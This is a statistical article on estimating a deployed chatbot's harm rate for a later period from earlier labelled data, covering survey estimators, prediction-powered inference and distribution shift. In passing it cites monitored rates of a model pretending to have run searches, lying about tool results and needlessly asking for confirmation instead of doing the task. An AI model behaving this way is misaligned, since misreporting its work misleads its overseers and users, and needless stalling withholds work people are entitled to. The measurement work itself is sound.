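# Estimating a later deployment's harm rate from evaluation data collected at an earlier time

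## The rate to be estimated and the data available

An AI system that answers millions of people will give some harmful answers, and its developer, an auditor or a regulator may need to know how many. They usually have people or another model label a set of the system's outputs as harmful or harmless, then report the share that are harmful. That share describes the period in which the system produced those outputs, but the decision based on it mostly concerns a later period with no labelled outputs yet, such as the weeks after a release or the current month. In the meantime, new users arrive, the developer edits the system's instructions, or a new model replaces the old one. Using the old share for the later period assumes that nothing important has changed.

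The problem is older than language models. It is usually called prevalence estimation or quantification, and its uses include counting COVID-19 infections in a country or automated accounts on a social platform (Wu and Resnick, 2024, *Calibrate-Extrapolate*). Much of the mathematics comes from survey statisticians, who have worked for a century on the related task of inferring a population's average from a small sample.

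A harm rate is the share of units in a stated period that meet a fixed definition of harm. A unit might be an assistant turn, which is one reply by the system. The evaluator collected labelled data in the earlier period, or period 0, which has harm rate $\theta_0$. The evaluator has to estimate $\theta_1$, the harm rate in the later period, or period 1.

### What a harm rate has to specify

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities, Risks* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) offers a template for such measurements: "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]". One of its examples is the prevalence of stereotyping in the outputs of a conversational search system in its current US deployment. For a harm rate, the amount is always a share. The evaluator still has to specify the unit, the definition of harm, the procedure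 for deciding whether a unit meets it, which traffic counts and the time window.

A harm rate depends on the unit counted and the time window. Suppose a chatbot holds 1,000 conversations of 20 turns each over two weeks, 500 in each week, and ten of the 20,000 turns are harmful. The harm rate is 0.05% per turn. Per conversation, it is 1% if the ten turns fall in ten different conversations, but only 0.2% if they fall in two. If two of the harmful turns came in the first week and eight in the second, the per-turn rate is 0.02% for the first week and 0.08% for the second. The per-user rate also grows with the length of the window, even if the system doesn't change, because a longer window gives each user more chances to receive a harmful reply. If 1% of users receive one in any given week, independently from week to week, then 3.9% receive at least one within four weeks.

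Published per-user and per-message rates differ just as widely. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures are 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. (These are rates of signals from users rather than of harm by the model, but the arithmetic of units is the same.) For suicidal thinking, the figures are 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages, but the two are defined differently. The user figure covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators and ideation.

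A definition also needs a procedure for applying it, and people who apply the same definition can disagree. Expert clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. When harm depends partly on who reads the reply, the definition also has to specify the reader. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluator who wants to know how toxic a reply seems to a particular demographic group but has ratings only from general crowdworkers. For rare events, small changes in procedure can change the estimate a lot, and OpenAI warns that its own estimates may change materially as its methods mature. A comparison between two periods therefore has to use the same procedure for both, or it will mix a change in measurement with a change in harm.

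Test sets built to provoke failures are poorly suited to estimating a deployment's harm rate because they don't represent its usual traffic. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that a sample from red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, is likely to vastly overestimate how common a harm is under typical use.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a complete specification, used for OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 Thinking. The unit is the assistant turn, and rates are reported per 100,000 turns. Each of 20 categories of misbehaviour has a written description and a frozen prompt for a grader model, which gives a yes-or-no label. The traffic is ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvement, excluding Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments,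 and all employee, enterprise, API and coding-agent traffic. The window runs from 7 to 21 days after release.

One category is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The reported rate of 35.2 cases per 100,000 turns is the rate of "yes" labels from one fixed grader, in a filtered slice of traffic, over two weeks. The researchers acknowledge that such procedures may be imperfect even after validation. Fixing the window in advance was sensible because misbehaviour rates can vary considerably while a model is deployed. In OpenAI's earlier deployments, the median variation within the life of a single model was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although edits to the system prompt and other adjustments during deployment complicate that comparison.

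### The realised rate and the expected rate

Even a complete specification leaves two numbers that could both be called the harm rate. The realised rate is the share of harmful units among the $N$ units that actually occur in the later period:

$$\theta_{1,N} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i ,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ is harmful and 0 if it is not. The expected rate is $\theta_1 = \mathbb{E}[y_i]$ under a superpopulation model, a probability model that treats the period's actual units as draws from a larger, hypothetical population.

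Statisticians have long estimated both kinds of target. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) cites Bowley, who in 1926 wrote of a sample drawn from a universe of $N$ persons or things, and Student, who in 1908 assumed an indefinitely large population that "need not actually exist". Survey samplers mostly kept to the finite population. They treat the labels as fixed, so chance enters only through the random choice of units to examine. The model-based school treats the labels themselves as random, which makes the population total random too. Valliant (2022), in *The Evolution of the Use of Models in Survey Sampling*, traces this school from Brewer in 1963 to Royall in 1970 and beyond. *Analytic inference in finite population framework via resampling* (2018) describes the goal of inference about a superpopulation as learning about the process that generates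 the finite population.

A language model draws each reply at random from a distribution over possible replies, so the same question can get a harmless answer many times and a harmful one once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model that looks safe can give harmful replies so rarely that an ordinary test would miss them, yet often enough for them to appear at the scale of a deployment. The realised rate therefore depends on chance both in what users ask and in how the model replies.

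Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, split the error of an estimate accordingly. Leaving out their scaling factors, for an estimate $\hat\theta$ the split is

$$\hat\theta - \theta_1 = (\hat\theta - \theta_{1,N}) + (\theta_{1,N} - \theta_1).$$

The term $\hat\theta - \theta_{1,N}$ arises because the evaluator has labels for only some of the units. Labelling every unit would remove it, but $\theta_{1,N} - \theta_1$ would remain because the period's traffic is only one random draw. If units are independent, the standard deviation of this second term is $\sqrt{\theta_1(1-\theta_1)/N}$. For a harm rate of 1%, that is a negligible 0.003 percentage points with ten million turns, but 0.1 points with ten thousand, which is large enough to matter. Turns from one user or one conversation tend to resemble each other, so the true spread is usually wider. For very rare harms, the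 term matters even with heavy traffic. If one turn in ten million is harmful in expectation, a month of thirty million turns will contain three harmful turns on average, but about one month in twenty will contain none and have a realised rate of zero, even though the underlying rate is unchanged.

The same formula can estimate either the realised rate or the expected rate. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that the variance and what a confidence interval covers depend on the target, and asks researchers to choose it deliberately. Someone checking a forecast against events, or counting the people affected, needs the realised rate, while someone deciding whether to run the same system for another month like this one needs the expected rate. NIST, the US standards institute, makes a parallel distinction in its *New Report* (February 2026) for benchmarks, the fixed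 sets of questions on which developers compare models. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly those questions, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar ones. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Here $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ stand for expected rates. Each period has its own superpopulation, and nothing in the mathematics obliges the two to agree.

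### A worked example

In an invented example, a chatbot's developer worries about unsafe advice on medicines. Deciding whether a reply is unsafe takes a trained annotator, so the developer also computes an automatic monitor score $s$ for every turn. The score is easy to compute but predicts harm imperfectly, and the developer uses it to sort turns into low, medium and high bins.

| Score bin | Earlier share of turns | Earlier harm rate | Later share of turns | Later harm rate |
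|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 0.02% | 80% | 0.02% |
| Medium | 9% | 1% | 17% | 2% |
| High | 1% | 20% | 3% | 20% |
| All turns | 100% | 0.308% | 100% | 0.956% |

The bottom line follows from the rows above it. If $w_t(b)$ is the share of turns in bin $b$ during period $t$, and $r_t(b)$ the harm rate in that bin, then

$$\theta_t = \sum_b w_t(b)\, r_t(b).$$

For the earlier period the three products are 0.018%, 0.09% and 0.2%, which add up to $\theta_0 = 0.308\%$. For the later period they are 0.016%, 0.34% and 0.6%, so $\theta_1 = 0.956\%$, a little over three times as high.

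Instead of this table, the evaluator has a calibration sample from the earlier period, which is a simple random sample of 10,000 correctly labeled turns. On average, it contains 9,000 low-scoring turns, of which 1.8 are harmful, 900 medium-scoring turns, of which 9 are harmful, and 100 high-scoring turns, of which 20 are harmful. The evaluator must therefore learn how scores relate to harm from only about thirty harmful turns. Real calibration samples are often worse. Guerdan and colleagues note that crowdworkers may decline to rate highly sensitive content, in which case the labels under-represent the material that matters most.

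### What the evaluator has from the later period

Before a release there is no later traffic, so the evaluator has to forecast both the shares $w_1(b)$ and the rates $r_1(b)$. One way is to have the new model answer conversations that users held with its predecessor, as Williams and colleagues did.

Once the system is running, the developer can score every turn as it arrives. The scores give the later shares without new labels, but the developer has to make an assumption about the later harm rates. Wu and Resnick worked under these conditions when they estimated the weekly share of toxic comments on news topics through 2022. Crowdworkers had labelled social-media comments from August 2021 for toxicity, and for later comments the researchers used only the scores of an automatic classifier, Jigsaw's Perspective API. Their estimates were 12.93% on YouTube, 9.39% on Twitter/X and 7.75% on Reddit.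 Different estimation techniques gave different answers for the same week.

The evaluator may instead be able to label a few later turns. If those turns are chosen at random, their labels can be used to estimate $\theta_1$ directly, without assuming that anything stayed the same. But when harm is rare, a few labels provide little information. In the example, 500 random later turns contain fewer than five harmful ones on average. Wu and colleagues, and also Mozer, discuss methods that get more information from such a sample by combining it with predictions for all the unlabelled turns.

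### How the later period can differ

When there are few or no later labels, the estimate depends on which features of the earlier data still hold. The joint distribution of score $s$ and harm $y$ can be written as $P(s)\,P(y \mid s)$ or as $P(y)\,P(s \mid y)$, and the kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of scores or other features, $P(s)$, changes while the harm rate at each value, $P(y \mid s)$, stays the same. New users are the usual cause. If a pharmacy chain starts sending its customers to the chatbot, more turns concern medicines and more fall in the medium and high score bins, but a turn with a given score is as likely to be harmful as before. Williams and colleagues list other events that change what people ask, including new applications, world events and the seasons.

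A conditional shift, which machine-learning researchers also call concept drift, is a change in the harm rate at a given score or feature value, so $P(y \mid s)$ changes. For example, a developer might edit the system prompt, the instructions placed ahead of every conversation, to ask for shorter replies, and the chatbot might then begin to drop warnings about maximum doses. A monitor that reacts mainly to the drug names in a question would still give the same scores, but more of the medium-scoring replies would be unsafe. Guerdan and colleagues assume that no such shift occurs, and acknowledge that this requires the recorded features to be rich enough to account for the ratings in both periods.

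That requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because a single score is a poor summary of a text. Wu and Resnick show that a pure covariate shift in the underlying text can appear as a conditional shift when the evaluator sees only scores. Suppose the example's medium bin contains questions about common painkillers, with a harm rate of 0.5%, and questions about combining prescription drugs, with a harm rate of 3%. In the earlier period, one medium-scoring turn in five is about combinations, so the bin's harm rate is 1%. In the later period, three in five are, and the bin's rate rises to 2% even though the chatbot handles each kind of question as it did before.

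In a prevalence shift, the overall harm rate $P(y)$ changes, but the distribution of scores among harmful units and among harmless ones, $P(s \mid y)$, stays the same. A new model version might cause such a shift if it makes the same sorts of mistakes as the old one, only more often. Harm rates do change sharply between versions. In the data of Williams and colleagues, lying about tools rose from 65.0 to 206.8 cases per 100,000 turns between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while confirmation hacking (needlessly asking for confirmation instead of doing the task) fell from 45.0 to 17.6. We cannot tell from these rates whether a monitor would score the two versions' harmful replies similarly.

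A prevalence shift raises the odds of harm by the same factor in every score bin. If the example's rise from 0.308% to 0.956% had come from a prevalence shift, the harm rates in the three bins would have risen to about 0.06%, 3.1% and 44%. The overall harm rate would have tripled while the mix of scores hardly changed, with the high bin growing only from 1% to 1.4% of turns. For the same reason, the two assumptions have opposite effects on an estimate. Wu and Resnick find that assuming a stable harm rate at each score damps any change in the scores, whereas assuming stable score distributions among harmful and harmless units amplifies it, sometimes so much that the estimate reaches 0% or 100%.

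They suggest asking whether the text determines the label or the label shapes the text. If people judge a product review helpful because of its length and politeness, the text determines the label, and covariate shift is the natural model. If a buyer already recommends the product and then writes the review, the label comes first and shapes the text, which suggests prevalence shift. Some harms fit the first case, such as hateful replies, where the label depends on the words. Others fit the second, such as misreporting a tool's output, where the reply is only evidence of what the model did.

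Deployments seldom involve only one kind of shift. A new version can bring new users and a new system prompt on the same day. The shift in the worked example is also mixed. The harm rate in the medium bin doubles, which rules out a pure covariate shift, and the share of harmless turns that score low falls from 90.3% to 80.8%, which rules out a pure prevalence shift.

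## Choosing an estimator when labels and target share a period

Suppose the developer in the worked example only wants the harm rate for the earlier period. The calibration sample comes from that period, so nothing has shifted between the labels and the target. Several standard estimators are then trustworthy even if the monitor is poor. This is no longer guaranteed when there is a time gap, so it is important to understand why it holds here.

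Suppose the earlier period contains $N$ = 10 million turns, of which only the $n$ = 10,000 in the calibration sample $L$ have labels $y_i$. A working model turns each monitor score into a predicted value $m_i$, such as the harm rate the developer expects in that score bin. The target is the realised rate $\theta_{0,N}$. Below, $\bar m_N$ is the average prediction over all turns, and $\bar m_L$ and $\bar y_L$ are the average prediction and label in the sample.

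### Four estimators

The labelled-sample mean makes no use of the scores:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{lab}} = \bar y_L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in L} y_i .$$

This estimator is right on average but imprecise. With about 31 harmful turns in the sample, its standard error is 0.055 percentage points, so a 95% interval around 0.308% runs from about 0.20% to 0.42%.

The average prediction, $\hat\theta_{\text{pred}} = \bar m_N$, covers all ten million turns, so it has almost no random error. But any average error in the working model biases the estimate by the same amount. If the model's harm rate for the high bin is 15% when the true rate is 20%, the estimate is 0.258% instead of 0.308%, and scoring more turns does not reduce this error.

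The difference estimator corrects the average prediction by the average residual in the labelled sample:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{diff}} = \bar m_N + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in L}(y_i - m_i).$$

If the model predicts too little harm, the labelled turns will on average contain more harm than it predicted, and the second term adds the shortfall back.

The generalised regression estimator, or GREG, scales the contribution of the predictions:

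$$\hat\theta_{\text{reg}} = \bar y_L + \hat\beta\,(\bar m_N - \bar m_L),$$

where $\hat\beta$ is the slope of a least-squares line through the sample's labels and predictions. The formula comes from using that line, $\hat\alpha + \hat\beta m_i$, as the working model. Least-squares residuals sum to zero in the sample, so the correction term vanishes and leaves $\hat\alpha + \hat\beta\bar m_N$. Substituting $\hat\alpha = \bar y_L - \hat\beta\bar m_L$ gives the expression above. Survey statisticians usually regress on several features at once, and *High-Dimensional Variance Estimation for the Generalized Regression Estimator* (2026) gives the version for many features and unequal chances of selection.

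The difference estimator, rearranged as $\bar y_L + (\bar m_N - \bar m_L)$, is the same formula with a slope of 1. A slope of 0 gives the labelled-sample mean.

The term in brackets adjusts for chance differences between the scores in the sample and those of all turns. Suppose the sample contains 120 high-scoring turns instead of the expected 100, along with 900 medium and 8,980 low, and that 24, 9 and 2 of these are harmful, respectively. The labelled-sample mean is 35 in 10,000, or 0.35%. If the working model has the right harm rate for each bin, its average prediction is 0.348% in the sample but 0.308% over all turns. The difference estimator subtracts this excess of 0.040 percentage points from the labelled-sample mean and gives 0.310%.

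### Prediction-powered inference and its survey origins

Machine-learning researchers mostly know these formulas as prediction-powered inference (PPI). Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced PPI in 2023 to combine many predictions with a few trusted labels. Their estimate of a mean is the average prediction plus a "rectifier", the average residual among the labelled units. Mozer points out that this is exactly the difference estimator of Cassel, Särndal and Wretman from 1976.

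The tuned version, PPI++, multiplies $\bar m_N - \bar m_L$ by a number $\lambda$, which makes it the regression estimator with $\lambda$ in place of $\hat\beta$. The variance is smallest when $\lambda = \mathrm{Cov}(y,m)/\mathrm{Var}(m)$, the slope that the regression estimates.

PPI extends the older survey correction to quantiles, regression coefficients and any other quantity that minimises a convex loss, and it comes with convenient software. But a harm rate is a mean, which the survey formulas already cover, and the survey literature also offers decades of results on unequal sampling and on how to divide a labelling budget.

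The same estimators suit a fixed evaluation set. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, treat such a set as the whole population and label a random subset of it. In their case study, they examined whether language models gave substantively different answers about the 2024 US election when told different things about the user. Human annotators supplied the labels and GPT-5-mini supplied the predictions.

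### Why a wrong working model causes no bias

Let $I_i$ be 1 if turn $i$ is in the labelled sample and 0 otherwise. Under simple random sampling, every turn has the same chance $n/N$ of selection. If the developer fixed the predictions before drawing the sample, $I_i$ is the only random quantity in the difference estimator, and its expectation is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_{\text{diff}}] = \bar m_N + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{n}{N}(y_i - m_i) = \bar m_N + \theta_{0,N} - \bar m_N = \theta_{0,N}.$$

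The predictions cancel, so their quality doesn't affect the average of the estimates over repeated samples. *Model Assisted Data Integration* (2026) notes that one could even use the same constant as the prediction for every unit, though this may increase the variance.

Turns need not have equal chances of selection. If turn $i$ has chance $\pi_i$, the developer divides its residual by $\pi_i$ before adding it up:

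$$\hat\theta_{\text{diff}} = \bar m_N + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in L}\frac{y_i - m_i}{\pi_i}.$$

If every prediction is set to zero, this becomes the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, the standard weighted mean of survey sampling. The same proof holds as long as every $\pi_i$ is known and above zero. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (Dagdoug and Haziza, 2026) describes two common ways this condition fails. The list used for sampling may omit part of the population, or a rule may exclude units below some threshold. A developer who sends only medium- and high-scoring turns to annotators is applying such a rule. In the example, the low bin contains about 6% of all harmful turns, and the estimate for that bin would depend only on the working model.

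*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives an even shorter proof for the expected rate $\theta_0$. The average prediction has expectation $\mathbb{E}[m]$ and the average residual has expectation $\mathbb{E}[y-m]$, so their sum has expectation $\mathbb{E}[y]$. The two $m$ terms cancel only if the labelled and unlabelled turns come from the same distribution.

The regression estimator is only approximately unbiased, although Mozer describes it as unbiased too. Its slope depends on which turns were sampled, so its predictions vary with the sample. With one slope and thousands of labels, the resulting bias is small compared with the standard error.

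### The variance and what each term means

Over repeated samples, $\bar m_N$ is a constant. The difference estimator therefore varies only through the sample mean of the residuals $e_i = y_i - m_i$. Under simple random sampling without replacement, each $I_i$ has variance $\frac{n}{N}(1-\frac{n}{N})$. Each pair has covariance $-\frac{n}{N}(1-\frac{n}{N})/(N-1)$, because selecting one turn leaves slightly less room for the others. Adding up these terms gives

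$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{design}}(\hat\theta_{\text{diff}}) = \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\frac{S_e^2}{n}, \qquad S_e^2 = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(e_i-\bar e)^2 .$$

$S_e^2$ measures how much the residuals differ from one another, so a model that is wrong by the same amount everywhere adds nothing to it. The divisor $n$ is the number of labels. The factor $1-n/N$, the finite-population correction, is zero when the developer has labelled every turn.

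For the expected rate $\theta_0$, the total variance is the average design variance plus the variance of the realised rate:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{diff}}) = \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_y^2}{N} = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_y^2-\sigma_e^2}{N},$$

where $\sigma_e^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ are the superpopulation variances of the residuals and labels. The term $\sigma_e^2/n$ is the cost of learning the average residual from only $n$ labels. The other term reflects chance in the period's traffic.

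PPI's default formula is slightly different, $\sigma_e^2/n + \sigma_m^2/N$, because it treats the labelled and unlabelled data as separate draws. The two agree when residuals are uncorrelated with predictions. (For a labelled sample taken from within the pool, Mozer prints a formula that subtracts a further $\sigma_e^2/N$. That does not follow from the decomposition above, but the discrepancy is tiny when $N$ is much larger than $n$.)

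In the worked example, the choice of target makes no practical difference because the standard error is 0.052 points either way. The choice matters more when the predictions are good or the sample is a larger part of the population. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference under Non-Informative Complex Survey Designs* (2026) reports a survey that sampled only 3% of the population, in which one estimator had a standard error of 2.601 for the superpopulation mean and 2.080 for the finite-population mean. Predictive covariates had removed so much of the residual variance that chance in the population itself accounted for over a third of the variance that remained.

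When predictions are poor, the difference estimator can be less precise than the labelled-sample mean alone. For a general slope $\lambda$, the residual variance is $\sigma_y^2 - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,m) + \lambda^2\sigma_m^2$. The difference estimator ($\lambda = 1$) is more precise than ignoring the predictions ($\lambda = 0$) only if $\mathrm{Cov}(y,m)/\sigma_m^2$ exceeds one half. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026) find in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* that this condition is often not met in practice. The best slope multiplies the variance of the labelled-sample mean by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between labels and predictions. Arbour and colleagues say the regression version does "no harm" because useless predictions get a slope near zero.

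In the example, suppose the developer's only prediction is a flag that is 1 for every high-scoring turn and 0 for the rest. Four in five high-scoring turns are harmless, so the slope is only 0.2.

| Estimator | Prediction for each turn | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled-sample mean | None | 0 | 0.055 |
| Average prediction | High-score flag | +0.692 | about 0.003 |
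| Difference | High-score flag | 0 | 0.095 |
| Regression | High-score flag | about 0 | 0.052 |
| Difference | True harm rate of the bin | 0 | 0.052 |

Using the flag without tuning nearly triples the variance relative to the labelled-sample mean. Converting the flag into a probability, or letting the regression scale it down, avoids this increase. Arbour and colleagues also recommend continuous predicted probabilities over yes-or-no predictions. Averaging a language model's answers over several random draws is one way to get these probabilities.

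Rescaling or shifting the scores doesn't improve the regression estimator, because it leaves their correlation with the labels unchanged. Emmenegger and colleagues likewise prove that when predictions are recalibrated with data from other tasks, any gain over ordinary tuning must come from a non-linear relation between predictions and labels. If the developer codes the three bins as 1, 2 and 3, the regression estimator cuts the variance by about 6%. Replacing those codes with the bins' harm rates, which rise much more steeply, cuts it by 13%.

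Even a 13% reduction in variance is modest, equivalent to about 1,500 extra labels. Most of the remaining variance comes from not knowing which high-scoring turns are harmful, even when we know that 20% of them are. Small gains are also common elsewhere. Arbour and colleagues cite a benchmark of 50 biomedical trials in which adjusting for covariates cut the variance by a median of 13% for continuous outcomes and 5% for yes-or-no outcomes.

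### The dispute over models

The probabilities in the proofs above come from the random choice of turns to label. Survey statisticians call this design-based inference, and hardly anyone in the field challenged it for about two decades in the mid-twentieth century. Brewer (2014), in *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling*, recalls trying to discuss population models with Morris Hansen of the US Census Bureau in 1966. Hansen cut him off with "We don't need models". Brewer traces the dominance of design-based inference to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. Two Italian statisticians, Gini and Galvani, had chosen 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that their averages matched the national figures on seven variables. Neyman showed that the chosen districts differed substantially from the country on other important variables.

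Richard Royall reopened the question in 1970. His argument, set out in *The Model Based (Prediction) Approach to Finite Population Sampling Theory*, is that the sampled values are already known, so estimating a population total means predicting the values outside the sample, which requires a model connecting the two groups. In his example, 32 American hospitals discharged 3.1 patients per bed in one month, so he would predict about 1,240 discharges for another hospital with 400 beds. He would make the same prediction however the 32 hospitals were chosen, because it does not use the selection probabilities.

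His best objection to design-based inference is that an estimator can be unbiased over all possible samples but biased given the sample that the statistician actually drew. In the example, a developer who has drawn 120 high-scoring turns can see that the sample contains too many of them. In samples with that many, the labelled-sample mean is too high by 0.04 points on average, which is nearly its whole standard error. Valliant points out that, for sample means in general, this conditional bias shrinks no faster than the standard error as samples grow, so intervals from unbalanced samples will not have their stated coverage.

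Design-based statisticians reply that no working model is exactly true. Hansen, Madow and Tepping showed in 1983 that a departure from the model too small to notice in most samples could still distort a model-based estimate considerably. The bias matters more in larger samples, because the standard error shrinks while the bias stays the same. For example, the working model that puts the high bin at 15% instead of 20% has an average prediction about 0.05 percentage points too low, whatever the sample size. With 10,000 labels, the difference estimator using the same wrong model has a standard error of 0.052 points, so it is about as accurate as the model's average prediction. With 40,000 labels, its standard error halves to 0.026 points, and it is clearly better. Brewer concludes more generally that, unless the model holds exactly, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator will be more efficient beyond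 some sample size.

Royall recommended balanced samples, which match the population in average unit size and other known features. He never claimed that his models were true, and balance protects an estimate against several kinds of error in the model. He also accepted random selection as a guard against unconscious bias, but he disputed the claim that only random selection could justify an inference.

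Model-assisted estimation combines a model, which supplies the predictions, with random sampling, which supplies the correction and the standard error. According to *Sample survey theory and methods*, the resulting inferences are valid in large samples whether or not the working model is true, but their efficiency depends on how closely the model matches the population. Brewer would also combine the two approaches, relying more on the model when the sample is small and more on the randomisation as it grows.

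The compromise is hard to improve on when the labels come from the target period. In the binned example, both schools even get the same estimate if the developer estimates each bin's harm rate from the calibration sample itself, because the residuals then sum to zero in every bin and the average prediction equals the model-assisted estimate. The schools can still disagree about the standard error. Conditional on the bins' sample sizes, as Royall would calculate it, the standard error is 0.049 points for the sample with 120 high-scoring turns. It would be 0.055 points for a sample with only 80, since the developer would know less about the bin that matters most. The conditional figure is more informative to report. Only about 31 of the calibration sample's 10,000 labeled turns are harmful, so the sample is closer to Brewer's small-sample case than one would expect from its size.

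### Flexible predictors and sample splitting

The unbiasedness proof assumed that the predictions were fixed before sampling. A monitor trained on other data satisfies that assumption, but a developer may want to train a better predictor on the calibration sample, perhaps a neural network that reads the whole conversation. An, Dagdoug and colleagues (2026), in *Agnostic Model-Assisted Estimation with Machine Learning for Survey Data*, give the exact bias that results:

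$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_{\text{diff}}] - \theta_{0,N} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{I_i}{\pi_i},\, \hat m_i\right),$$

where $\hat m_i$ is the fitted prediction. Each covariance measures how much the prediction for a turn depends on whether that turn was in the training sample.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a predictor memorises the label of every turn in the calibration sample and predicts zero for all others. Its residuals in the sample are all zero, so the correction and the estimated standard error are also zero. The estimate is 31 harmful turns out of ten million, or 0.0003%, which is about a thousand times too low. Real predictors overfit less than this, but Dagdoug and Haziza warn that highly adaptive ones can still shrink the sample residuals and make the estimated standard error too small. This can also affect comparisons between estimators. In the survey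 with the 3% sampling fraction, GREG had the smallest reported standard error, but its residuals came from the same observations used to fit the regression, so the small figure does not show that GREG was more precise.

Cross-fitting fixes this problem. The developer randomly divides all ten million turns into two or more folds. For each fold, they train the predictor only on labelled turns from the other folds, then use it to predict every turn in the fold left out. These predictions go into the difference estimator as before. The memorising predictor would now give zero for every turn in the left-out fold, so its residuals would equal the labels and the estimate would equal the labelled-sample mean.

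Under Poisson sampling, where each turn is sampled independently, cross-fitting makes the estimate exactly unbiased again. A simple random sample has a fixed size, so more labelled turns in one fold mean fewer in another, and the folds are not quite independent. Weighting each residual by the share of its own fold that has labels, instead of by the overall $n/N$, restores exact unbiasedness. Dagdoug and Haziza say that using the overall share usually causes only a small bias.

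With cross-fitting, the predictions only have to settle towards some stable target as the sample grows. They can do so slowly, and the target may differ from the true harm rates, because small errors in the predictions largely cancel. Changing each prediction by a small amount $h_i$ changes the difference estimator by the average of $h_i$ over all turns minus its average over the labelled turns, and under random sampling that difference is zero on average. The average prediction has no such cancellation, so An and colleagues warn that the predictor's errors carry over in full to a purely model-based estimate. In their simulations, cross-fitting substantially reduced bias and improved interval coverage for adaptive predictors.

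Cross-fitting matters little for a model with three bins, which has too few parameters to memorise the labels. It also gives each predictor fewer labels to learn from. Two folds would leave only about fifteen harmful turns for training each predictor, which is very few for a neural network, while ten folds would leave about 28.

### Where the labels have to come from

All of these guarantees require the labelled turns to be a random sample from the target population, or at least every turn in that population to have had a known, nonzero chance of being labelled. The calibration sample meets this requirement for $\theta_0$ but not for $\theta_1$. No turn from the later period could have entered a sample drawn in the earlier one, so the probability of being labelled, $\pi_i$, is 0 for every turn in the target population.

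The developer can still compute the difference estimator by averaging predictions over the later turns and adding the average residual from the calibration sample. But that residual measures the working model's error in the earlier period, so it corrects the later estimate only if the average error has stayed the same. More labels from the earlier period would make the estimate of the old error more precise, but they would not show whether the error has changed. Cross-fitting would not help either, because it only removes the dependence between the predictor and the sample.

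The average error can change even if the chatbot and its users do not. Mozer points out that providers of language models often update them without notice. If one version of a model scored the labelled turns and a newer version scores the later ones, the old residuals may no longer reflect the errors in the new scores.

In a similar case, Royall would not apply his ratio of 3.1 discharges per bed to hospitals in France, even if a random sample from both countries had left out the French ones by chance. His test is whether the same model can reasonably describe both groups. An evaluator who uses earlier labels to estimate a later harm rate has to make the same judgement, so the estimate is model-based in Royall's sense, even when it comes from a model-assisted formula.

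## How earlier labels distort the estimated rate and its variance

An evaluator with labels from only the earlier period can estimate the later harm rate and calculate a standard error and a 95% interval. The estimate will usually be biased, and the standard error does not account for this bias. The table in the worked example gives the true rates for both periods, so it shows how large both problems can get.

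### The bias of three estimators

Let $m_0(s)$ be the harm rate among earlier turns with score $s$, and $m_1(s)$ the harm rate among later turns with the same score. Let $F_0$ and $F_1$ be the distributions of scores in the two periods. Averaging the harm rates over the scores gives the overall rates:

$$\theta_0 = \int m_0\,dF_0, \qquad \theta_1 = \int m_1\,dF_1 .$$

With three bins, these integrals are the weighted sums from the worked example. Bias is the expected estimate minus $\theta_1$, so if the bias is negative, the estimate understates the harm on average.

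The simplest estimator carries the old rate forward. Its expected value is $\theta_0$, and its bias has two sources. To separate them, add and subtract $\int m_0\,dF_1$, which is the rate the later traffic would have had if the harm rate at every score had stayed the same:

$$\theta_0-\theta_1 = \underbrace{\int m_0\,d(F_0-F_1)}_{\text{traffic term}} + \underbrace{\int (m_0-m_1)\,dF_1}_{\text{rate term}} .$$

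The traffic term is the error from ignoring the new mix of scores, and the rate term is the error from ignoring changes in the harm rate at a given score. In the example, $\int m_0\,dF_1$ is 80% of 0.02%, plus 17% of 1%, plus 3% of 20%, or 0.786%. The traffic term is 0.308 − 0.786 = −0.478 percentage points, and the rate term is 0.786 − 0.956 = −0.170 points. Together they make the estimate 0.648 points too low, so it is about a third of the true rate.

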